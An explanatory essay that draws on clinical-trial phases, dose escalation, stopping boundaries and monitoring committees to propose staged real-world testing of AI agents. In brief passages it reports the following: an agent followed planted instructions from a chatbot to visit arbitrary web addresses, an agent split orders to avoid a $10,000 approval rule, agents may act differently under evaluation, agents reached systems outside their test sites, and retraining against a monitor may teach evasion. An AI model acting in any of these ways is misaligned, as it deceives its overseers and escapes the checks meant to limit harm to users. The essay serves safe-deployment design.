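# Staged real-world testing of AI agents: what clinical trials and field-release rules can teach

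## What a staged trial is and what it would mean for an AI agent

A staged trial tests something new in the real world in steps. Each step lets it affect a little more of the world than the last, and someone reviews the results before allowing the next. Drug developers work this way, moving from a few dozen volunteers to thousands of patients, and so do biologists who take a modified insect from the laboratory to a cage and then to open country. Since 2025 several governments and research institutes have recommended something similar for AI agents.

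An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or spending money. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on a definition, but that agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. Most current agents combine a large language model, which has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, with software that turns the model's output into clicks, commands and payments.

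For example, an employee types that she has to be in Lisbon by noon on Tuesday and can spend 600 euros. A chatbot would answer with advice, but an agent reads her calendar, searches the airlines' sites, picks a flight, pays with the company card and emails the hotel to say that she will arrive late. If it misreads the date, it will already have paid for the wrong flight and sent the hotel the wrong information by the time she notices.

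### Why laboratory tests fall short

A developer can usefully rehearse all of this with a simulated airline, a pretend card and imaginary travellers, but the rehearsal leaves things out. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) list the omissions in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. Testers run agents for short periods, give them few tools, try them apart from other agents and feed them tidy inputs. These simplifications make testing feasible, but each hides some way of failing. Real airline sites time out and change their layout, and a page may carry text that someone planted to mislead agents. Google and several Singapore agencies tested for that last danger, as IMDA recounts, by having an agent interact with a chatbot whose replies contained harmful instructions. In some instances the agent went to arbitrary web addresses because the chatbot had told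 it to, a weakness the testers found because they had thought to look for it.

Test scores also depend on the test's setup. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and a result in one format did not predict the size of the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by an international group of scientists, describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in use. As one example, it cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

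Simulation can also miss rare failures. Suppose the booking agent buys the wrong ticket once in every thousand trips. A developer who simulates 500 trips has a 0.999^500, or about 61%, chance of seeing no wrong tickets. If the agent is then released to 50,000 travellers, about 50 of them will get a wrong ticket on their first trip. Reid and colleagues suggest correcting for the difference between simulation and reality by multiplying the simulated failure rate, p, by a safety factor, n, which is larger when the simulation is less trustworthy. If p is 0.1% and n is 10, the developer should plan for a failure rate of 1%. This is sensible, but the simulation alone can't determine n, and if it shows no failures, the corrected rate is zero whatever n is. To learn how far off the simulation was, someone has to let the agent book some real trips.

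### Exposure

Exposure is how much of the real world a tested system can affect. It has five measures: number of users, permissions, running time, number of copies, and how far people can undo the system's actions. A tester can change any one of them while holding the other four constant.

| Measure | Low exposure for the booking agent | Higher exposure, all else unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Ten volunteers in one office | Every employee of the firm |
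| Permissions | Reads calendars and proposes flights | Pays for flights without asking |
| Running time | Stops after each booking | Watches for delays and rebooks for a month |
| Copies | One agent takes requests in turn | Five hundred agents work at once |
| Reversibility | Buys only fares with free cancellation | Buys non-refundable fares |

Official guidance focuses on two measures, users and permissions. IMDA advises firms to start with trained or experienced users, more secure tools and lower-risk internal systems. Permissions can be finely graded. An agent with write access to a database can damage it, so a firm can limit the agent to reading or require a person's approval before it writes.

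Running an agent continuously for a month is a different test from thirty separate one-day runs, because the agent keeps its history as it runs. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may behave quite differently after many rounds of interaction, losing track of early instructions as the record grows.

Running many copies adds a further problem, because a group of agents can fail even when each one works properly alone. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an invented retailer, where one agent keeps the shelves full and another keeps cash available. When the cash agent starts requiring the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, the stock agent starts splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999. Testing either agent alone would not have revealed this. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies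 in five countries, points out that the number of copies can also rise without anyone choosing it, since some agents start sub-agents to handle parts of a task.

Reversibility is the hardest of the five to judge. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can reschedule them, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It also describes Dayos, a software company that sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles password resets and access requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos classes the first group as fully reversible. An access setting can be changed back, but it is less clear that the effects can be undone if the wrong person read something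 while they had access.

### Stages, sites, gates and stopping rules

A stage is a period of testing with a fixed limit on exposure. For the booking agent, a stage might last four weeks, with ten volunteers, refundable fares and human approval before every payment. The site is the place, set of accounts or group of users to which the testers intend to confine the test. Here it would be ten calendars, one company card and a list of booking sites. The site's boundary is blurred from the start, because the agent is meant to email the hotel, which is outside it. Blocking all outside contact would make the agent safe to test, but it could not then arrange travel.

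The stage ends with a gate, a decision about whether testing may move to the next stage, based on evidence named in advance. The firm might require fewer than one wrong booking in 200. A stopping rule is a condition, fixed before the trial, that requires the testers to halt it, such as any payment to a merchant who is not on the list. If evidence is missing, a gate keeps testing from advancing, while a trial with only a stopping rule continues until something goes visibly wrong. Naming the evidence in advance matters for both, because a team that has worked on an agent for a year can usually find a reason to dismiss last week's failure as a fluke.

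A decision at a gate can also move an agent back to an earlier stage. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in steps, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw them.

IMDA describes how Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) has done something close to this. GovTech introduced two coding agents in October 2025 and a third the following April. At first, only its own employees could use them, only on systems outside critical infrastructure, and with no connection to external tools. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and a controlled route to approved tools. The next stage extends the agents to developers in other agencies, then to vendors and contractors, but the new tool connections go to GovTech's own developers first. Introducing new users and new permissions separately is good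 experimental practice because it leaves fewer possible causes to investigate when something breaks.

The published account lists lessons from the first stage, such as faults in network settings and the burden of constant approvals, but it doesn't specify a gate, meaning a result that would have kept the agents in that stage.

### Containment and confinement

Something being tested may still escape its test site. *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), a US National Academies report on organisms engineered to spread a gene through a wild population, separately defines "containment" and "confinement", which it found researchers often used interchangeably.

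The committee uses "containment" to mean physical restrictions, human-made or natural, that prevent unintended or uncontrolled release. A greenhouse is containment for a modified plant. The equivalent for the booking agent is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which it can reach only the listed booking sites.

The committee defines confinement as the use of ecology or biology to keep an organism from persisting in the environment when nobody intended it to or can control it. An organism that depends on a nutrient absent from the wild may escape, but it will not last. Software can have a similar dependence. If the agent's language model runs on the developer's servers and the access key expires every hour, a copy of the agent's software on another machine stops working when the key expires. For software in general, containment means technical barriers around the site, and confinement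 means built-in limits on how long the software lasts or how far it spreads once outside.

The analogy has two weaknesses. An agent built on an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, needs no key, much like an organism that carries its own nutrient. Switching an agent off also does not undo the payments it has made, the messages it has sent or the files it has changed.

The National Academies committee expected each phase of gene-drive research to need some combination of the two that would not defeat the purpose of the study. The same tension arises with software agents, because a test that permanently shuts down each agent after an hour cannot show what an agent would do over a month.

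### Three jobs

Staging limits the harm of a mistake, yields evidence for the next step, and gives someone a point at which to refuse to go further. A trial can do one of these well while failing at the others. A firm that gives its booking agent to ten volunteers and records nothing keeps the harm small but learns very little. A firm that automatically widens access from 1% of its staff to all of them over a week, unless an alarm sounds, may collect excellent data without anyone having to approve the expansion.

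Limiting harm during a trial can make it harder to gather evidence. Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's collection, built an agent to answer outsiders' questions. Its employees vet outsiders' messages before the agent sees them, filtering out attempts to manipulate it or extract secrets. The company expects to drop this control as the agent becomes safer and more reliable. But good behaviour on vetted messages is little evidence of how the agent would handle the unvetted ones it would receive in the next stage. Staff could help fill this gap by trying the blocked messages on a copy of the agent in a sandbox. Reid and colleagues make a more general point, that the close human oversight that makes a pilot safe can mask problems that appear only once the oversight relaxes. They want testers to use each stage to check the findings of the one before, and to investigate any discrepancy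 before going on.

A trial can be kept from moving to its next phase only if some person or body has both the power to refuse and a reason to do so. The National Academies committee wrote that in gene-drive research, the move to the next phase may depend on local communities and regulators as well as on the researchers' own milestones. With AI agents, the organisation that wants to proceed usually makes the decision.

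No regime for general-purpose agents combines limits on exposure at each stage, evidence requirements set in advance and someone outside the developer who can refuse approval. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners offer recommendations. Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. That accountability mostly takes effect after harm has occurred. A fuller regime would have to draw on drug trials, the rules for releasing modified organisms, medical AI and AI companies' own experience, including the 2026 tests in which agents reached systems outside their sites.

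Those older regimes mostly assume that the thing being tested stays the same. A pill in a late trial is chemically identical to the pill in the early one. An agent may have a new model or a longer memory by then, and Reid and colleagues argue that even rewording its instructions or adding a tool means, in effect, testing a different agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may also behave differently during an evaluation. If the agent changes between stages, the evidence from one stage may not describe what enters the next. If it acts outside its site, the limit on harm has already failed, and a refusal may come too late to reverse what it has done. The question is therefore which of its three jobs staged testing can still do when an agent can change or act outside its site.

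## How drug trials raise exposure phase by phase

Drug trials show staged testing in its simplest form because the drug stays the same throughout. Developers test it first in animals, then in a few dozen people in Phase I, a few hundred in Phase II and up to a few thousand in Phase III. If a regulator approves the drug, doctors can prescribe it far more widely, and researchers keep looking for harm in Phase IV.

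### What each phase is for

Developers use animal studies to learn which organs a drug damages, at what dose, and how quickly the body clears it. Most candidates never get past this stage. Before giving a drug to people, a developer in the US must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the animal results and a written plan of the trial, called a protocol. The FDA then has 30 days to review them and can put the trial on hold.

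The participant numbers and pass rates in the table come from *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research. An endpoint is the result a trial is designed to measure.

| Phase | Question | People | Typical endpoint | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | How much can people tolerate? | 20 to 100 | Serious side effects; level of the drug in the blood | About 70% |
| II | Does it seem to work in people with the disease, and at what dose? | Up to several hundred | Side effects; an early sign of benefit, such as a smaller tumour | About 33% |
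| III | Does it help patients more than a placebo or the usual treatment? | 300 to 3,000 | An outcome that matters to patients, such as survival | 25–30% |
| IV | What harm appears in wider or longer use? | Several thousand | Rare and delayed side effects | None: the drug is already on sale |

Phase I usually takes several months, and Phase III can take four years. By the FDA's figures, of 100 drugs that enter Phase I, 70 reach Phase II, 23 reach Phase III and six or seven get through Phase III. Other recent estimates put the success rates for the three phases nearer a half, a third and a half, which would leave about eight drugs. IQVIA (2026), a health-data company, found that success rates across the industry held steady, while development times matched the longest of the past decade.

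Developers have to prove that a drug is both safe and effective. In the later phases, drugs fail more often because they do not work than because they do harm. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the FDA, explains in Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* that the most rigorous evidence comes from randomised trials, in which patients are randomly assigned to get the drug or not. He argues that companies would run fewer of these trials if no regulator could refuse approval.

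The gate in the booking agent example, fewer than one wrong booking in 200, covered only errors. A Phase III gate would also depend on whether employees with the agent travel more cheaply, or with fewer mishaps, than employees who book for themselves. A firm could test this by randomly choosing which employees get the agent first.

### Setting the first dose

Researchers usually choose the first human dose from animal data alone. The FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) gives the standard calculation. In each species tested, researchers find the highest dose that causes no significant increase in harmful effects compared with untreated animals. They convert it to a human dose, by default in proportion to body surface area, which means dividing a rat's dose per kilogram by 6.2 and a dog's by 1.8. They normally take the lowest result and divide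 it by a safety factor, usually 10.

Suppose rats tolerate 50 mg per kilogram and dogs tolerate 10. The rat's dose converts to a human dose of 50/6.2, or 8.1 mg per kilogram, and the dog's to 10/1.8, or 5.6. The dog gives the lower figure, so the first human dose should be no more than a tenth of that, 0.56 mg per kilogram, or about 33 mg for a 60 kg person.

The factor of 10 is a convention, which the FDA calls "a historically accepted value." The agency advises increasing it when toxicity rises steeply with dose, when the damage is irreversible or comes without warning signs, when doctors cannot monitor the damage, or when the drug acts on a target in the body that nobody has tried to treat before. Reid and colleagues' multiplier for simulated failure rates serves a similar purpose for agents, and the same list would help in choosing it. An agent that can delete records without leaving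 a log should have a larger multiplier than one that drafts emails for a person to check.

### The 3+3 rule

Phase I researchers then raise the dose in steps. In cancer trials, where the volunteers are patients and the drugs are often toxic, the traditional method is the 3+3 rule. Researchers fix a list of doses beforehand and define which side effects count as serious. They treat three patients at the lowest dose and wait, typically a few weeks.

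- If none of the three has a serious toxicity, the next three patients get the next dose.
- If one does, three more patients get the same dose. The researchers go higher only if all three of the new patients avoid serious toxicity.
- If two or more patients at a dose have serious toxicities, that dose is too high and escalation ends.

The highest dose at which no more than one patient in six has a serious toxicity goes forward to Phase II.

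Suppose a trial plans to test a drug at 30, 60, 100 and 150 mg. None of the first three patients has trouble at 30 mg, so the next three get 60 mg. One of them develops severe liver inflammation. Three more patients take 60 mg without serious side effects. Since only one of the six patients at that dose was seriously harmed, the trial moves to 100 mg. Two of the three patients who take 100 mg fall seriously ill, so nobody gets 150 mg, and 60 mg becomes the recommended dose. The trial has treated 12 patients and seriously harmed three.

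A rule this simple makes many mistakes. If a dose seriously harms a proportion *p* of patients, the chance that researchers will go on to a higher one is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

The first term is the chance of no serious toxicity in three patients. The second is the chance of exactly one case, followed by none in the next three patients. The total is 91% for a dose that harms 10% of patients, 49% for one that harms 30%, and still 17% for one that harms half. Three or six people are too few to measure a risk with any precision, and later trials use more patients and statistical boundaries for stopping. The rule's main virtue is that it fixes the response to every possible count before any patient gets sick, when no one yet has a reason to explain away a bad result.

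### TGN1412

A low starting dose gives little protection if the test animals cannot have the reaction that people will have. A Phase I trial in London showed this in 2006. The German company TeGenero had developed TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells called T cells, and hoped to use it to treat rheumatoid arthritis and a cancer of the immune system. According to *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010), monkeys had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram every week for four weeks. The volunteers were to receive 0.1 mg per kilogram, one five-hundredth as much. That was cautious by the standard of the FDA's default method, which scales large proteins such as antibodies by body weight, then divides by 10, and would have allowed 5 mg per kilogram.

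Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) described the trial in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. From 8 a.m. on March 13, staff of Parexel, the contractor running the trial, infused eight healthy men at ten-minute intervals, six with the drug and two with a placebo. After about an hour, the men on the drug developed severe headaches, then back pain, nausea and fever. Their immune systems were releasing large amounts of cytokines, signalling proteins that drive inflammation. Within 16 hours all six were in intensive care, and their lungs and kidneys were failing. Doctors gave all of them dialysis and put two on ventilators. All six survived, one after 21 days in intensive care.

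The sixth man received the drug at 9 a.m., according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). The earliest headache began 50 minutes after an infusion, so the first man could have fallen ill about ten minutes before the last infusion. Attarwala writes that he did fall ill before that infusion. Blood samples went to an outside laboratory, and the doctors at the trial unit did not have the results while the men were getting worse.

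A letter on TeGenero's letterhead had told the ethics committee that a cytokine reaction was possible but the risk was low. The Royal Statistical Society found that neither the committee nor the regulator's medical assessor had questioned the short gaps between volunteers. The volunteers' information sheet said that dosing would be staggered, but gave "practical reasons" for it.

*TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* later offered a possible explanation for the monkeys' good health, based on effector memory T cells, which develop after exposure to infections. In laboratory tests on human cells, these were the main cells that released cytokines in response to the drug. Macaque T cells lose the drug's target when they become effector memory cells, while human T cells keep it. Laboratory rodents live in such clean conditions that they never develop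 these cells. If this is right, no dose, however high, could have produced the reaction in these animals. A simulated airline site that never contains planted instructions has the same defect, because an agent that would obey them will still pass, however many times the developer runs the test.

The British government asked an expert group led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to recommend changes. The group wanted researchers to dose one person first and wait before dosing anyone else (CORDIS, *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*), a practice called sentinel dosing. Its final report made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*), including a more conservative approach to dosing (PharmaTimes, *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*). For higher-risk drugs, researchers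 would start from the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, instead of working down from the highest dose that seemed harmless in animals.

The Royal Statistical Society asked for each protocol to justify the interval between volunteers, and to state the expected number of adverse reactions at each dose and how long safety-related laboratory results would take. If Parexel's staff had waited two hours after the first infusion, one man would probably have fallen ill instead of six, provided that the first man received the drug. A quarter of the volunteers were to get a salt-water placebo, and waiting after one of those infusions would not have revealed the drug's danger.

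For some drugs, a two-hour wait would be far too short. Attarwala also describes a pilot study in which 43 patients took fialuridine, a treatment for hepatitis B, for two or four weeks. The initial examinations showed no liver damage. In week 13 of the next trial, one patient suddenly developed liver toxicity, and the researchers stopped the drug for everyone. Seven more patients still developed severe liver damage, probably because the drug had already built up in their cells' DNA. Five of them died, and the other two survived only with transplants. The wait between steps has to be as long as the slowest serious harm takes to appear, and researchers may not know how long that is.

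### Why Phase IV exists

Even a trial of 3,000 people will probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. Trials also tend to leave out patients who are frail or have several illnesses, and many end sooner than ordinary treatment would. In *Different Phases of Clinical Trials and What They Mean*, the cardiologist Vallerie McLaughlin explains that Phase IV lets researchers study groups such as the elderly and test new uses for a drug.

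Merck withdrew rofecoxib, a painkiller it sold as Vioxx, in September 2004 after just such a trial of a new use. Millions of people had already taken the drug, which the FDA approved in 1999. In 2000 a large study found more heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib than among those on naproxen, an older painkiller, but Merck attributed the difference to a protective effect of naproxen. The company then compared rofecoxib with a placebo in about 2,600 people to see whether it prevented growths in the colon. Forty-six people on rofecoxib had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events, compared with 26 on the placebo, and the difference appeared only after about 18 months.

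Heart attacks are common in older people, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to blame the painkiller. Harm from an AI agent could be similarly hard to trace. Travellers often miss connections, and if the booking agent caused them to miss slightly more, nobody would notice without a comparison group.

### What counts as a dose for an AI agent

*What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (Begoli, Bridges and colleagues, 2021) adapts the phases of drug trials to AI tools that defend computer networks. It proposes four phases. Testers would check the design on a small scale, try the tool against malware in a controlled setting, repeat this at large scale in a simulated network, and then monitor the tool in real use, where they could recall it. The tests become larger and more realistic, but the tool has no real-world exposure until the fourth phase, when it goes straight into production.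 Begoli and colleagues also describe a limited pilot on real networks, which would add a step between the simulation and full use, but they had not yet completed one.

The scheme has nothing like a dose. In a drug trial, researchers can set the dose exactly, and a small increase usually changes the effect only slightly. Carpenter points out that the FDA approves a drug together with how often and by what method it is given, and that trials are partly meant to trace the dose-response curve, which relates the amount taken to the size of the effect. For the booking agent, the candidates for a dose are the number of copies, the running time and the permissions.

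Copies are the easiest to count. If each copy buys a wrong ticket once in 1,000 trips, ten times as many copies will make ten times as many mistakes. Adding copies is more like adding patients to a trial than raising the dose, but copies vary much less than patients do. A trial of 3,000 people uncovers unusual side effects partly because the people differ. Five hundred copies of the booking agent share one model, so a web page that fools one will probably fool the rest. The variety has to come from the travellers and their trips. If all 500 copies book the same trip to Lisbon, the firm learns little more than it would from a few copies, while risking far more money.

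Running time is more like a dose. A tester can raise it from an hour to a day to a week, and stop raising it when errors start to increase. The FDA accepts a smaller safety factor when animals have taken a drug for longer than the volunteers will, and a developer could similarly run an agent in simulation for two months before a live stage of one month. But the fialuridine trial showed that good results from short exposures don't guarantee that longer ones are safe. If the booking agent's record of its work outgrows its memory on the eighth day, a one-week stage will miss the resulting errors.

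The comparison with drug trials is weakest for permissions, which determine what kinds of harm an agent can do. Doubling a dose from 30 to 60 mg usually produces more of the same effects, and results at 30 and 100 mg help researchers estimate the effects at 60. But months of experience with an agent that reads calendars tell testers very little about what it will do once it can make payments. Drug responses are not always smooth either, so the FDA lists a steep dose-response curve as a reason for caution. Researchers can then start at a lower dose, but testers can't do the same with a permission such as deleting a file, because it can't be granted in part.

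Permissions can also create risks in combination that none creates alone. For example, an agent can leak private files only if it can both read them and send data out. Ten permissions make 45 pairs and 1,024 possible sets, far more than most firms could test in live use. Adding a permission is therefore more like adding a second drug, which may interact with the first, than like raising the dose. Whenever an agent gains a permission, the cautious course is to return to something like Phase I, with one copy, short runs and a few trained users.

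Some permissions include a number that a tester can raise in steps, like a dose. The firm might let the booking agent spend 50 euros per trip, then 200, then 600. The limit has to apply to total spending on the trip, since an agent can split a large purchase into small ones, as the stock agent in Reid and colleagues' example did. The firm could use a rule like 3+3 to decide whether to raise the limit, but with different numbers. Cancer doctors tolerate one serious toxicity in six patients because those patients may die without treatment, but no firm would tolerate one fraudulent payment in six bookings. Bookings are also much easier to get than patients, so the firm can require 200 good ones at each limit.

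Sentinel dosing needs less adjustment. One copy makes some bookings, and the firm waits to see the results before starting any more. If it instead starts a new copy every ten minutes and an employee reads the logs once a day, as many as 144 copies could be running before anyone sees the first mistake. The employee may not be able to spot the mistake from the logs, either. A ticket that the agent buys in March for the wrong day in May looks fine until the traveller reaches the airport, so the firm must either wait two months or have someone check each ticket against the traveller's calendar.

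## Stopping rules and data monitoring committees

Under the 3+3 rule, researchers count the people who fall seriously ill and act on that number. A count isn't enough in a Phase III trial, because some patients in both groups will die whatever they take. As results arrive over months or years, someone has to keep judging whether a gap between the groups is larger than chance would produce.

### Why repeated looks mislead

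Suppose a firm lets a random half of its employees use the booking agent while the other half book for themselves, then compares how many in each group miss a connection. If the agent makes no difference, a test at the 5% level will still find a "significant" difference in one trial out of 20. That is the risk when the firm runs the test once, at the end. If a manager runs it five times as the data come in, and stops at the first significant result, the risk is higher because each test is another chance to find a difference by luck.

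When there is no real difference to find, five independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%, of trials. Repeated looks at the same trial aren't independent, because each includes all the earlier data, so the real figure is lower, about 14%. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe published this calculation in 1969, along with figures of 8% for two looks, 19% for ten and 25% for twenty. If the looks continued indefinitely, a false alarm would eventually be certain.

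### Two ways to set the boundary

Requiring a bigger gap at each look keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial at 5%. Statisticians measure the gap in standard errors, where one standard error is roughly the gap that chance alone tends to produce. With a single look, 1.96 standard errors is enough.

In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same, higher boundary at every look. Two years later Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and falls at each later look. For five equally spaced looks, their boundary at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*).

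| Look | Share of data in | Pocock: gap needed (p-value) | O'Brien–Fleming: gap needed (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 (0.016) | 4.56 (0.000005) |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 (0.016) | 3.23 (0.001) |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.63 (0.008) |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.28 (0.023) |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.04 (0.041) |

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop early but harder to declare a finding at the last look. A gap of 2.2 standard errors at that look counts as a finding under O'Brien–Fleming but not under Pocock. To keep a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial with Pocock's boundary has to plan for about 21% more patients than a trial with one look, while O'Brien–Fleming adds only about 3%. Drug companies often prefer O'Brien–Fleming for that reason, and because a few deaths can swing an early comparison.

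Both methods originally required evenly spaced looks at the data, which busy committees can't always manage. Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed this requirement in 1983. In their method, the planners decide in advance how much of the 5% false-positive risk can be used by the time any given share of the data is in, and the statistician calculates the boundary whenever the committee meets.

### Why harm needs less proof than benefit

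A company that stops a trial early to announce a benefit is asking doctors to give the drug to many more people, so it should have strong evidence. Early results tend to overstate a drug's benefit, because a trial is most likely to cross the stopping boundary when chance has made the drug look better than it is. Stopping early also leaves less time for slow harms, such as rofecoxib's, to appear.

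Withholding a new drug doesn't require proof that it is dangerous. If the evidence suggests that the drug is hurting volunteers and offers little hope of benefit, continuing the trial until the harm is certain would injure more of them to answer a question that hardly matters. Planners therefore often set a strict stopping boundary for benefit and a looser one for harm. The harm boundary can't be too loose, because checking five times for harm alone, without adjusting for the repeated checks, would stop about 7% of trials of harmless drugs.

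A false alarm does less damage in a test of an agent than in a drug trial. A firm can pause the booking agent for an afternoon, read the logs and start it again, whereas a drug trial that stops rarely resumes. A stopping rule for an agent can therefore be more sensitive, at least for harms that testers can investigate quickly. For claims of benefit, however, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) supports requiring stronger evidence. It covers trials that randomly give people access to AI, and sets a significance threshold of 0.005, ten times stricter than usual, for new claims about cause and effect.

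The case for acting on weak evidence of harm is less clear when a product is already in wide use. Doctors who believe in a drug may go on prescribing it unless the evidence against it is strong.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause ventricular extra beats, in which the left lower chamber contracts before it has filled. These beats can turn into a fatal rhythm, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains, so doctors reasoned that suppressing them would save lives. In 1985 the FDA approved flecainide, which suppresses extra beats well, for a more serious rhythm disorder, but doctors also gave it and a similar drug, encainide, to people who had only extra beats. Safety data had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in patients with heart disease, according to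 *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in 1987 to find out whether the drugs prevented deaths. The patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, as *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* describes. Some doctors thought it unethical to give such patients a placebo. Each patient first tried the drugs openly. Doctors had been judging the drugs by whether they suppressed extra beats, and only patients in whom a drug did so were randomly assigned to either that drug or a placebo.

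The planners first intended a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit, but the trial's monitoring board had them add a boundary for harm. In its early reviews, the board saw results for two coded groups without knowing which was on placebo. By March 30, 1989, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of the 725 on placebo. In April the board recommended stopping both drugs, and the institute did so.

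That gap is about 3.9 standard errors. A trial that applied the O'Brien–Fleming boundary to harm would have continued after its first look, because the boundary there is 4.56 standard errors, and more patients would probably have died. The final count, after an average of ten months of follow-up, was as follows.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
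|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs killed roughly one in 21 patients who took them. A doctor treating 50 such patients might have expected about two deaths in those ten months, seen four, and blamed them on the heart attacks.

The institute continued testing the third drug, moricizine, in a second trial, CAST II. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it. This trial also ended early.

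The scope of the result is still disputed. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* points out that few CAST patients had had the procedures that now routinely restore blood flow after a heart attack. It also notes that later guidelines extended the warning to related drugs and other heart conditions without data on them. Stopping a trial protects its participants but also ends the collection of evidence that might show who else is at risk.

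CAST is a warning against adjusting an agent based on a convenient sign of trouble. If a developer retrains an agent until an automatic monitor stops flagging its messages, the agent may have stopped misbehaving, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. The developer can tell which only by counting the harm itself, such as wrong payments or altered files.

### Data monitoring committees

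The board that stopped CAST was a data monitoring committee, a group independent of a trial's sponsor that sees the accumulating results and can recommend halting the trial. The idea dates to 1967, when Bernard Greenberg, a biostatistician, led a review of large trials for what was then the National Heart Institute. Greenberg's group worried that researchers who had spent years on a trial would be poor judges of when to end it. The group recommended that outside experts review the results as they came in, and that the institute have a way to stop a trial early. The Coronary Drug Project, a large trial of drugs to prevent repeat heart attacks, was among the first to set up such a committee.

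A typical committee has a few doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician. Before the trial begins, the members agree on a charter that sets how often they meet, what data they get, who may attend and which stopping boundaries they will use. Meetings usually have two parts. The sponsor can attend the open part, which covers matters such as recruitment. In the closed part, a statistician who does not otherwise work on the trial shows the members the results for each group.

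The sponsor's staff do not see those results while the trial is running. If they knew the drug was ahead, they might be tempted to change the main endpoint or the length of the trial, and doctors who heard the news might refuse to let patients take the placebo. The committee itself needs to know which group is which. In the early CAST reviews, the board couldn't judge the coded gap between the groups without knowing its direction, because it would have wanted much more evidence before stopping if the gap favoured the drugs.

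The committee can recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial, but the sponsor decides. The boundaries are also advisory, since members may know things a formula leaves out, such as the results of another trial.

The FDA published guidance on these committees in 2006 and a draft revision in 2024. The agency recommends a committee mainly for large trials that measure deaths or serious illness. US rules require one only for some emergency research in which patients cannot consent. The FDA advises sponsors to keep people with serious conflicts of interest off the committee and to have someone outside the sponsor prepare the results by treatment group. The draft also considers committees that follow one drug through several trials, which would suit an AI agent tested in many stages.

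### What a clean record can rule out

A committee overseeing an agent might often have no deaths or payments to compare, because nothing has gone wrong. It would still need to know how much evidence of safety a record without incidents provides.

If an agent causes harm in a proportion *p* of tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance of *n* clean tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

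(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

With any higher rate, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in 20, so the testers can rule it out with 95% confidence. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3+3 rule lets researchers raise the dose after three clean cases, but three cases rule out very little. The approximation doesn't work for so few, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63% on the rate of serious harm, so a dose that seriously harms six people in ten can still pass. After 200 clean bookings, the booking agent's error rate could be as high as 1.5%. The firm needs about 600 clean bookings to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 200. If one of them goes wrong, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the firm needs about 950 bookings in total.

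A record of 30,000 tasks without a harmful event rules out any rate of harmful events above one in 10,000. But if the developer then releases the agent to users who give it a million tasks a day, a rate at that upper bound would mean 100 harmful events a day. Lowering the bound to one event a day would take three million tasks without a harmful event.

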